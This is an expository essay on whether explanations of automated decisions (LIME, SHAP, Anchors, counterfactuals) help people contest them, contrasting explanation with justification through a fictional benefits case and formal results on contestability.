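# Justification versus explanation as the basis for contesting automated decisions

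## Automated decisions and the two questions a refused person can ask

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to approve or reject loan applications, employers to screen CVs, schools to flag suspected cheating, and public authorities to start or stop benefits. The person concerned is the decision subject. The institution that uses the system and answers for the result is the decision-maker. If the decision subject objects, a reviewer hears the challenge and can confirm, change or annul the decision.

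A person refused by an automated system can ask how it reached that result: which information it used, how much each item counted, and what would have changed the outcome. She can also ask whether the refusal is right, given the rules that apply and the evidence about her. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records institutions should keep about their decisions, follows common usage in calling the answer to the first question an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and the answer to the second a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. Most technical research in the past ten years has focused on explanations. There is dispute over how much they help a person who wants a refusal reversed, and understanding that dispute requires a rough knowledge of how the systems work.

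### From a record to a score to a decision

A decision-maker turns to prediction when it needs to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a student cheated. The bank does have a record of the applicant's age, salary, existing debts and past payments, which engineers call features, or inputs. A machine-learning procedure builds a model from a large set of past cases with known outcomes. The model takes a new person's features and returns a score, typically an estimate of the probability that she has the property in question. To turn scores into decisions, the institution sets a threshold and treats people above it differently from people below it.

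Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this as a formula. The decision is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise, where x̃ is the record the institution holds on a person, p̂ is the model and τ is the threshold. The marks over the letters show where the computation can differ from the facts. The model p̂ only estimates the true probability, which nobody knows. The record x̃ may be wrong about the person; for example, it might include a court judgment against someone else with the same name.

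Even a perfect model with a perfect record of the applicant could give only a probability. A young applicant with a high salary and few debts will very likely repay, but she may lose her job and default. Any institution that decides by a probability threshold therefore accepts that some of its decisions will be wrong. Freiesleben and his co-authors call this inductive risk, and they regard how much of it to accept as an ethical choice for the decision-maker. A bank that requires a higher probability of repayment turns away more people who would have repaid and lends to fewer who will default. The bank cannot determine from the data which of those errors is worse.

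People subject to automated decisions rarely see how those decisions are made. *How the Machine Thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons for this opacity: companies and states keep their systems secret on purpose, most people lack the training to read code or statistics, and machine-learning models are hard to read in themselves because of their scale and the way they work. Each reason calls for a different remedy. A disclosure order can deal with secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither does much about a model that is itself hard to read. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that such a model's internal state may consist of millions of interconnected variables.

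### Ways of explaining a single output

Several well-known methods explain an opaque model by changing its inputs, running it again, and seeing what happens to the output, without examining the model's internals.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method generates many altered copies of one person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The weights apply only to records similar to that patient's, and if the model's output varies erratically even among those,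 no simple sum will describe it well.

Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

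SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also gives every feature a number. It starts from the model's average output and divides up the distance between that average and this person's score:

score = average output + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M

How much a feature adds can depend on which other features are already known, so the method averages over every possible order of revealing them. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only division that meets three conditions: the contributions add up exactly to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for no less than before. Exact calculation takes a lot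 of computation, so software usually approximates the values.

Neither method makes clear how far its numbers apply to a slightly different person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, made this criticism of their own method, LIME, and proposed Anchors instead. An anchor is an if-then rule under which changes to the other inputs almost never change the output. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, one anchor was that if the person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict that she does not. The user defines "almost always" by setting a required precision, such as 95% of sampled cases, and the software searches for the shortest rule that reaches it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods like LIME and SHAP, counts Anchors as a borderline member of the family because it produces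 a rule rather than a number for each feature.

A counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have changed the output, is the easiest kind for a layperson to follow. In the example that Wachter et al. made standard, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan she would have got with £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for a small change to the record that flips the result, and the institution need not reveal how the model works. A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, though. A higher income might have flipped the result, and so might a smaller loan or a combination of the two. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how one compares a change in income with a change in loan size.

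### Recourse and contesting

How a person can use an explanation depends on whether she accepts the decision. Recourse means advice on what to change to get a better decision in future, such as paying off a debt and reapplying in a year. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) traces the idea to Ustun and colleagues, who built a tool that lists changes a person could make to flip a model's prediction. It also cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's observation that recourse in this sense assumes the decision was correct.

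To contest a decision is to claim that it was wrong and that somebody should review or reverse it. Freiesleben and his co-authors distinguish contesting a loan refusal from seeking recourse by what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and wants to change her circumstances so that she gets the loan and repays it. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan without any such change, and wants the decision corrected.

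Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns future decisions and assumes cooperation, while contesting a past decision is adversarial, and the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error. The two also require different information. "With one more internship you would have had an interview" is good advice but a weak basis for a complaint, whereas "If you had been white you would have had an interview" is useless as advice but a strong ground for a challenge. Features that a decision-maker may not lawfully or decently use tend to be ones people cannot change, so one counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes, and an institution that gives only helpful tips may leave a refused person with nothing to contest.

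Contesting a decision is often hard for more practical reasons. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that American state agencies failed to notify people of automated decisions or gave them too little information about how to appeal. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users whose content or accounts had been moderated. Of these, 230 appealed, and many had problems such as missing instructions or no reply. In their own study of 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, respondents disagreed about what contestability is but tended to think it calls for the same processes as challenging a human decision.

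### A fictional case

Nadia, an invented claimant, receives a single-parent supplement of 420 euros a month until the benefits authority stops it. Only people who do not live with a partner are eligible, and the authority must show that cohabitation is more likely than not. Its model estimates the probability that a claimant lives with a partner, and the authority stops the payment when the score exceeds 0.60. Nadia's score is 0.71.

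She asks why, and the authority answers fully. High electricity use, a second name on parcels delivered to her address, and two changes of address contributed most to her score. The authority also gives a counterfactual explanation, which is that she would have kept the supplement if her electricity use had been 20% lower.

Suppose the software ran as its designers intended, the contributions are faithful to the model, and anyone who reruns it with the lower electricity figure gets a score below the threshold. Nadia then knows how the authority's system arrived at its output, but she still does not know whether the authority had the right to stop the payment. The rule concerns a partner in the household and contains nothing about electricity. Two claimants with identical records would receive the same score, list and counterfactual even if one lives with a partner and the other lives alone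 with her child.

The counterfactual is close to absurd as recourse. Nadia could bring her score under 0.60 by turning down the heating, but this would not change who lives with her. In the loan case, good advice changes the underlying fact as well as the prediction. Turning down the heating would also work equally well for a claimant who does have a partner at home.

Nadia's score of 0.71 does not by itself settle the matter, even though it is more than one half and the authority need only show that cohabitation is more likely than not. If the model's estimate is exactly right, then of 1,000 claimants with Nadia's record, about 710 live with a partner and 290 do not, and the authority stops the supplement for all 1,000. Whether such a figure can prove something about one particular household is a question about law and evidence. So are the prior questions of whether the estimate deserves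 any trust and whether the record describes Nadia correctly. The list of contributions was not meant to answer any of these questions.

The explanation does give Nadia a place to start. Wachter and colleagues argue that a person who learns she was refused because of low income can check whether the lender had her income right. Nadia can likewise look into the second name on the parcels. But what she finds will help her only because it bears on whether she lives with a partner.

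### Where the debate came from

The argument over explanations began with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applicable from 2018, which includes a provision on decisions based solely on automated processing. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, wrote that the new law would in effect give people a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with an article whose title denies that the regulation contains such a right. Part of the disagreement was about the wording of the law, since an explanation is mentioned in the non-binding preamble, while the right to contest a decision is in a binding article. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued the same year for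 a right to "legibility".

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was worth having. Their 2017 article called it "probably not the remedy you are looking for", and the subtitle of their 2018 paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, moves on to a possible "right to better decisions". Counterfactual explanations came out of the same dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way around the legal and technical obstacles, and hoped they would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The method has since become the standard approach for recourse, but the case for using it to contest decisions is much weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues object that the 2017 proposal never showed how to tailor counterfactuals to contesting a decision, or when a challenge based on one should succeed.

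Moerel and Storm (2018) were among a few early writers who asked for more than an explanation. In *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, they agreed that the GDPR contains a right to explanation but thought that all sides of the debate were missing the larger point. The GDPR obliges institutions to demonstrate their compliance, and Moerel and Storm argued that an institution must therefore be able to show that the correlations its system uses are meaningful, unbiased and a legitimate justification for decisions about people. In their example, a decision subject learns from an explanation that the system counted her ethnic background against her. She contests the decision as discriminatory, and the institution then has to show that its use of this criterion is lawful. Moerel and Storm concluded that institutions owe people information, an explanation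 and a justification.

Their demand concerns the correlations that a system applies to everyone. The benefits authority might meet it by showing that high electricity use correlates with a second adult in the home and is not a proxy for ethnicity. Nadia would still not have been told the authority's grounds for concluding that she lives with a partner.

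## What an explanation reports and what a justification claims

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines explaining as informing the recipient about what actually happened in the decision-making process. An explanation is faithful if it reports this correctly. The benefits authority's list of contributions was faithful in this sense, even if the authority was wrong to stop Nadia's supplement.

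A justification is an argument that the decision is right, or at least permissible. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, lists what people expect it to contain: the facts of the case, the relevant provisions of law and contract, and a chain of reasoning that connects them. In Nadia's case the argument would run roughly like this:

1. The supplement is only for claimants who do not live with a partner.
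2. The evidence makes it more likely than not that Nadia lives with a partner.
3. The authority may therefore stop the supplement.

Nadia can contest the justification without disputing the explanation. She can dispute the second premise, and she may have a case against the first if the authority has misread the rule. She can also accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, for example because the law requires the authority to hear her before it stops a payment.

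A decision has one history, which can be described in many ways, but it can have several sound justifications. Where a rule leaves discretion, the opposite decision may also be justifiable. For example, a university department with one place left and two equally good applicants could justify admitting either.

Evidence can be part of both an explanation and a justification. *Record Sufficiency* assigns evidence to the question of how a decision arose, and the rule and the authority to the question of why the result holds. That division works for organising a file, but in an appeal, the papers that officials had in front of them are part of the decision's history and also support the second premise.

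### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree about what "explanation" and "justification" mean, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes. Some of the confusion comes from the word "explain", because one can also explain why a decision is right. The paper uses "normative explanation" for an account of why an act has its normative features, such as being wrong.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses Biran and Cotton's definition, in which a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes an explanation of how the system arrived at a prediction from a justification for believing that the prediction is correct. This second definition is too narrow for a person who has been refused. The prediction that Nadia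 lives with a partner could be correct, and the authority might still have to pay her if the rules allowed couples a three-month grace period.

Henin and Le Métayer drew the contrast more sharply in 2022. According to Tajouri and colleagues, they hold that an explanation transfers knowledge from the system to the person and is descriptive and intrinsic. A justification is normative and extrinsic, because judging an outcome good requires a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Nobody could therefore find a justification by studying the model alone.

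Tajouri and colleagues depart from this by denying that a justification must refer to an external norm and by holding that it is meant to secure the recipient's agreement. The second disagreement is substantial, but the first looks smaller than they suggest. One of their types, the "expressive" justification, appeals to values that the recipient recognises as her own, and those values are also a standard outside the system.

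*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not anyone acted on it. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has an infectious blood disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains why he donated but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. The same consideration can be both kinds of reason. If John had gone to his doctor to spare others the risk, that consideration would have both motivated him and counted in favour of going.

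For Babic and colleagues, an explanation needs motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. This distinction fits human decisions well, but it is less clear what a motivating reason is when a model produces the decision. They write that machines do not generally have readily discernible motivations. The nearest equivalent is the parts of the inputs and the model that produced the output. The officials who chose the model and set the threshold at 0.60 did have motives, perhaps to catch fraud or to save money, but Nadia could not learn those from a list of contributions.

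Babic and colleagues are also not quite consistent about what LIME and SHAP deliver. They first write that these methods promise motivating reasons but supply normative ones at most. Later they deny that the methods supply even a good normative reason, since an automatic approximation does not reliably track moral considerations. The later position is better, because a list of weights contains no norm and so cannot by itself count for or against a refusal.

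A stricter definition would also require the recipient to understand what makes the decision correct. Suppose an expert whom Nadia trusts reads her file and assures her that the authority was right. She then has grounds to believe the decision is correct, but she cannot say why it is. Under the stricter definition, she has no justification until somebody shows her the facts that make it correct, such as that a man sleeps at her address, keeps his clothes there and shares the bills.

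Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean the defence of using a model at all, for the whole population it will affect. They place the burden of proof on developers and institutions. This defence has an epistemic part, about the model's reliability, and a moral part, about matters such as fairness and legitimacy. They mention in a footnote that Dishaw holds the opposite view, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, mostly side with the broader use, since they define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. But they also allow for "local" justifications that help a person judge her own result.

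Below, "justification" keeps its narrower sense of an argument about one decision. A defence of the authority's model could be relevant to Nadia's appeal, but it would be identical for every other claimant.

### Must a justification persuade, or be sound?

Kolářová and Schmude have the least demanding account of justification. They drafted two examples for a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, before the plan was halted in 2020. One example sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification can harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system. Both are meant to help people deliberate, including about whether to contest a decision, rather than to give a factually correct answer. Such justifications have some value, because an institution that must offer reasons commits itself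 to something others can examine. But a system may violate every principle on its list, and Kolářová and Schmude themselves suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system follows them.

Tajouri and colleagues go further and want decisions to be justified in the eyes of their recipients. Their standard for success is the recipient's reasoned agreement, an idea they take from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. They apply it to Parcoursup, the platform that has handled French university admissions since 2018. The ministry defends the platform as lawful, which rejected applicants mostly do not dispute. But these applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, so the ministry's justification does not meet Tajouri and colleagues' standard.

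That seems hasty. A head of department they quote admits that very good candidates may miss out because places are limited. The disappointment of rejected candidates is therefore weak evidence that the university chose wrongly.

The test can also be too lenient. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and tells them that it prefers local people to support the local economy. They warn that this may be a socially acceptable story that hides a wish to exclude applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. An applicant might well accept the stated reason, and if her acceptance were all that mattered, it would count as a good justification even if it were a cover story.

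In places they use a weaker test and ask whether a reasonable person could accept the reasons while disagreeing with the outcome. This test depends on what Nadia has good reason to accept rather than what she does accept, which is close to asking whether the argument is sound. Babic and colleagues call for a "sufficiently acceptable" ethical justification but don't settle who has to find it acceptable. They do rule out a popularity test, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

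An appeal requires a distinction between whether a justification has been offered, whether it has been accepted, and whether it is sound. The authority has to offer a justification so that there is something to contest. Nadia appeals because she refuses to accept it. The reviewer must then decide whether the argument is sound.

### Four combinations

If explanation and justification are different things, either should be possible without the other. The table gives one case for each combination.

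| | Sound justification | No sound justification |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | A lender's software refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed a lawful limit of 45% of income, and they really do. | A simple formula for allocating organs counts a red sports car against a patient. |
| No faithful explanation | In a flu outbreak, an opaque model selects a patient for treatment. The rule is to treat the sickest first, and her fever and lung capacity put her among them. | An opaque model ranks 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, above 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, in a queue for kidneys. |

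Babic and colleagues use the example of a kidney allocation formula to show that understanding a system is not enough for trusting it. The formula is transparent and weighs legitimate factors properly, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth. A patient who drives one and receives a complete explanation learns that his car counted against him. The decision is fully explained but unjustified, because no defensible norm about kidneys makes cars relevant. But he learned of the defect from the explanation, so the example is a poor argument for doing without explanations.

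The flu patient's fever and lung capacity can justify the decision because somebody measured them independently of the model. If the model's score were the only sign that she was among the sickest, the hospital would first have to show that the score was good evidence of how sick she was.

The kidney queue also comes from Babic and colleagues, who find it hard to see how the place given to Tom, a Black patient in position 57, could be justified. They consider the defence that, if a coin flip had settled every position, the procedure might be called neutral and the result acceptable, whatever its racial pattern. They leave open whether to judge the process or the outcome. Either way, the defence depends on a true account of how the queue came about. Tom would be right to demand proof of that account, since a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws.

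A neutral process also cannot justify a decision unless some norm permits that process. Parcoursup's predecessor often used lotteries to choose between candidates of equal merit for oversubscribed subjects. As Tajouri and colleagues recount, France's highest administrative court stressed in December 2017 that the practice had no legal basis.

### Track records, citations, rationalisations and apologies

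A model's track record is evidence of how well it performs across many cases. Even an excellent record counts as heavily against the claimants the model gets wrong as against those it gets right, and the same is true of Nadia's score of 0.71. A track record can support a premise by showing how much weight a score deserves, but a justification also has to connect Nadia's score to her household.

The same holds for medicines. Babic and colleagues point out that people rightly trust paracetamol even though scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Clinical trials support giving it to people in pain. To justify giving it to a particular patient, a doctor must also claim that the patient is in pain and has no condition that makes the drug dangerous.

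Citing sources is not enough either. A refusal letter may name a section of the benefits act and list every document in the file without giving the reasoning that leads from those documents to the conclusion that Nadia lives with a partner. She could look up the section and the documents, but she would have no argument to answer.

"Rationalisation" has two uses in this literature. Babic and colleagues apply it to the output of LIME, meaning a failed explanation that purports to show how the model reached its result but does not. The word can also mean a justification that is composed after the decision and does not report what produced it. Such a justification may still be sound. Suppose Nadia appeals and an official then finds a current tenancy agreement in her name and a partner's. The model never had that document, so a justification that relies on it does not report what produced the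 decision, but it may well show that the decision was correct. Babic and colleagues accept that institutions will often compose justifications afterwards, though they consider a misleading one worse the more it misleads. There is a separate dispute about whether a reviewer should look beyond such a justification to the real basis of the decision.

An authority does not claim that its decision was right merely by apologising. If it apologises for an error, it concedes that it has no justification. It may also say that it is sorry to refuse someone while insisting that the refusal was correct, but then the apology is a courtesy and adds nothing to the argument. Babic and colleagues count respect for the refused person among the purposes of a justification. An apology can also show respect and takes less effort to produce, but a reviewer cannot test it against a rule.

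### When one statement serves as both

Some software applies a written rule directly. To illustrate Henin and Le Métayer's view, Tajouri and colleagues describe a lender that refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%, under a credit policy based on national regulation. Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month and pays €960 a month towards his debts. The software calculates his ratio as 48%, compares it with the limit and refuses him. "Your ratio is 48% and our limit is 45%" faithfully explains what happened. It is also a large part of a justification, because it states a norm and a fact that brings the applicant under it.

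The rest of the justification concerns the rule. In the dialogue that Tajouri and colleagues wrote for this case, the applicant objects that he recently found a permanent job that raises his income. The lender replies that the limit exists to prevent over-indebtedness and must apply equally to everyone. This exchange adds nothing to the explanation, which was already complete.

A mistake in the record can also undermine the justification while leaving the explanation true. If the applicant's income had already risen to €2,400, his true ratio was 40%. The explanation is still true because the software did compare 48 with 45, but the justification relies on the incorrect ratio of 48%.

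*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) generally treats an explanation as part of a justification, because a justification gives the main factors behind a decision and adds why the decision is right. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Schauer, who observed that people who give a reason for a decision typically cite a rule or principle broader than the decision. A lender who cites the 45% limit, for example, takes a position on every other applicant above it. An explanation of a learned model usually lacks this generality. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' worked examples, two recent defaults contribute 0.3 to an applicant's final risk score of 0.8. The lender is not committed to adding the same amount for the next applicant with two defaults, because the contribution may be different.

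How closely an explanation matches a justification depends on where the system's rule comes from. Following Barocas and colleagues, Kolářová and Schmude distinguish three kinds of system. Some carry out a rule that people have already written, as software for welfare eligibility does. Others learn to predict past decisions, as in automated grading. A third kind derives a rule from data after people have chosen a target to optimise, as in predictive policing. A model that learned from past decisions will reproduce what officials did, including any habit of departing from the rule. A faithful explanation of a refusal therefore describes how the case resembles earlier refusals, which may have been unlawful.

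People often choose a target that stands in for what they care about, because they cannot measure the thing itself. Huang and Grote mention health costs, which may not capture health needs, and a school's past results, which are not the best predictor of one pupil's grades. Two inferences then separate the inputs from the norm. If the authority trained its model on cases in which inspectors had recorded a partner, Nadia's electricity use is a sign of what an inspector would have recorded, and an inspector's record is a sign of who lives with her. The authority would have to defend both inferences before her electricity use could support a decision under the cohabitation rule, and a faithful report of the computation does not include either defence.

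Learned models do not always break the link so completely. Babic and colleagues suggest that a law school might agree that only college grades and admission-test scores should count, but not know how best to combine them, and let a model find the weights. An explanation of a rejection would then cite factors that count under the school's norm. But that norm would not justify counting the test score twice as much as the grades. For that, the school would need a further argument, perhaps based on how its earlier students performed.

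A legislature could also restore the link by making the proxy the rule. If the law treated any household above a certain electricity consumption as a couple, Nadia's meter reading would both explain the decision and help justify it. Proving that she lives alone would no longer help her, and she would have to challenge the law itself.

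## Why an explanation of the computation rarely shows that a decision is wrong

An explanation of a model contains no standard for judging it, but the reader usually supplies one. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how people learn what a model does, compare it with what they already know about the world, and conclude that the model has gone wrong if the two conflict.

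The best example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong, but the pattern in the data was real. Asthmatic patients watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and were treated sooner because doctors considered them high-risk. A test on further records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the pattern, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME to find that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture.

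An applicant can apply the same reasoning to a single refusal. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. She reasonably expects the opposite, so she concludes that the lender's model is faulty and that the refusal should be overturned.

Selbst and Barocas see value in this reasoning but have limited trust in it. Intuitions can be wrong, and many patterns are neither plausible nor absurd. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a specialist would have struggled to say whether that was an accident of the data. They admit in a footnote that while writing about the snow example, they disagreed over which animal was pictured in snow and had to look it up. The explanation would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped. Machine learning is useful largely because it finds patterns people would not think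 of, so Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document why they built a model as they did.

They worry mostly about unreliable intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a correct intuition, combined with an explanation, is not enough to justify overturning a decision.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Their argument compares three decisions about the same person, i:

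- The normatively correct decision is d\*(i) = y, where y is 1 if she has the property the decision-maker cares about and 0 if she does not.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where x is her true record, p(x) is the true probability that someone with that record has the property, and τ is the threshold.
- The actual decision, d̂(x̃), follows the same rule but uses the model's estimate p̂ and the record on file x̃.

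"Normatively correct" means only that the decision fits the decision-maker's own aim. For Nadia, y is 1 if she lives with a partner, a decision of 1 stops her supplement, and the threshold τ is 0.60. If the true probability for claimants with her record is exactly 0.71, stopping the supplement is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she lives alone. If the true probability is instead 0.55 and the authority stops the supplement because of the model's overestimate, it has failed to apply its own threshold properly. The decision is then epistemically incorrect even if she does live with a partner.

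Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to rank four levels of error from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest. "Near" means within some chosen distance of the person's record.

| Level | What is wrong | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person. | d̂(x̃) ≠ d\*(i) |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true record warrants. | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) |
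| Somewhere contestability | At least one decision near her is epistemically incorrect. | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near x̃ |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | At least one estimate near her is off. | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near x̃ |

If a person's record is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision about that person implies an incorrect decision in their neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood includes them. An incorrect decision implies an inaccurate estimate. Neither implication holds in reverse, and since most models make errors somewhere, errors at the bottom two levels are weak evidence about any one person's decision. Normative contestability is separate from these implications. As Nadia's case shows, a decision can be normatively wrong and epistemically right, or the other way round.

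### Counterfactuals and near neighbours

An applicant who learns that a tiny change would have got her the loan may object that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a continuity rule. It has exceptions, since a lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

If the rule holds for the applicant and her counterfactual, the correct decision is the same for both. The model's decisions differ, so one of them must be wrong. The proof establishes only that, and an artificial lender shows why. This lender knows one number about each applicant, x, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. It approves anyone whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5. But its model is inaccurate and estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The lender therefore approves only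 applicants whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Applicant's x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | approve |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | approve | refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. (The paper puts this neighbour at 0.25, where the estimate equals the threshold without exceeding it.) She has found a real error, but it is the lender's approval of people at 0.26, most of whom will default, and her own refusal was correct. The last two rows show the opposite case, in which the lender rightly approves the neighbour and wrongly refuses the applicant. Both refused applicants can truthfully say that somebody almost identical would have got the loan. To decide which of them should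 win, a reviewer would need to know how likely such people are to repay, which a counterfactual does not show.

A counterfactual can show a refused applicant that someone almost identical to her was approved. If both deserved the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, and she would win by showing that the other applicant deserved approval. But any threshold separates some people who are almost identical. Even a perfect model with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse an applicant at 0.49 and approve one at 0.51, so she cannot tell from a counterfactual alone whether the threshold is in the right place.

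### LIME and trends in the wrong direction

Monotonicity rules specify the direction in which a feature should affect a prediction. For example, if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should have at least as high a predicted probability of repayment. This rule has exceptions too, since very high incomes may come with volatile self-employment.

Suppose the rule holds near the applicant, but LIME gives income a negative weight. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that some estimate near her must then be inaccurate, provided that LIME's weighted sum fits the model well enough. Without that condition, the negative weight might just be the product of a poor fit. The requirement is

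E[(g(z) − p̂(z))²] < Var(w·zₖ)

where z is a randomly altered copy of her record, g is LIME's weighted sum, zₖ is the copy's income and w is its weight. The average squared gap between LIME and the model has to be smaller than the variation that income contributes to LIME's sum. The copies must also stay within the neighbourhood and vary each feature independently.

This conclusion is weaker than the one about counterfactuals because an estimate can be wrong without affecting the decision. For an applicant at x = 0.6, the artificial lender's estimate is 0.8 when it should be 0.6. The estimate falls as x rises, whereas the true probability rises, and LIME would report the estimate's downward trend perfectly. Yet the lender correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

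She got the loan, so she has nothing to contest. But a refusal can also be correct when the model's estimates are wrong. Suppose that, as income rises over some range, the true probability of repayment rises from 10% to 20% while the model's estimate falls from 40% to 30%. Every estimate in that range is wrong, and so is the direction of the trend, but if the threshold for approval is 50%, every refusal is correct.

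### Anchors and sufficient reasons

People also have intuitions about what is enough to justify a decision, for example that large savings are enough to justify a loan. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for the model to reach its decision. If the anchor leads to refusal, the intuition calls for approval, and the two sets of conditions overlap enough, the model must be wrong about at least one similar applicant.

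Suppose the model refuses 95% of the altered copies that meet the anchor, and 20% of all copies meet both the anchor and the intuitive rule. Approved copies that meet the anchor then make up at most 5% of all copies, so the model refuses at least 15% of all copies even though they meet the rule. If the rule is correct, those refusals are wrong. In general, this argument guarantees that some copies meet the rule and are still refused only if the share of copies meeting both the anchor and the rule exceeds the anchor's error rate.

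The theorem has a problem because it assumes that the intuitive rule applies to the applicant herself. If a correct rule covers her and calls for approval, her refusal is epistemically incorrect, and she can show this without looking at her neighbours. The paper's counterexample avoids the problem only because its applicant, at 0.55, falls outside the rule, which covers people below 0.5. The negative result therefore holds only for applicants whom the rule does not cover.

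The applicant can make that argument without the anchor. She needs the rule, the facts that make it apply to her, and the refusal letter. Together, the rule and the facts are a justification for approving her, and she could present it without knowing anything about the model.

### The credit-data examples

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrated the three conflicts on real data by training two decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. They used a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, 700 classed as good risks and 300 as bad.

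One decision tree had no limit on its number of splits. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614 for this applicant. The appendix does not report whether LIME fitted the tree closely enough for the theorem to apply, but the counterfactual shows independently that a larger request would have helped. If asking for more never makes someone a better risk, the tree was wrong either to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one, but the conflict doesn't show which.

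The other tree, at most three questions deep, refused all 83 training applicants who had certain current-account codes and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. The researchers set this anchor against the rule that applicants who want a loan for more than 31 months and have savings coded 3 or above should get the loan. In the training data, 29 applicants met that rule, and 10 of them also met the anchor. The applicant whose refusal produced this anchor was in fact a good risk, so the tree was wrong. But the researchers knew this from the recorded outcome, which a lender would not have when deciding.

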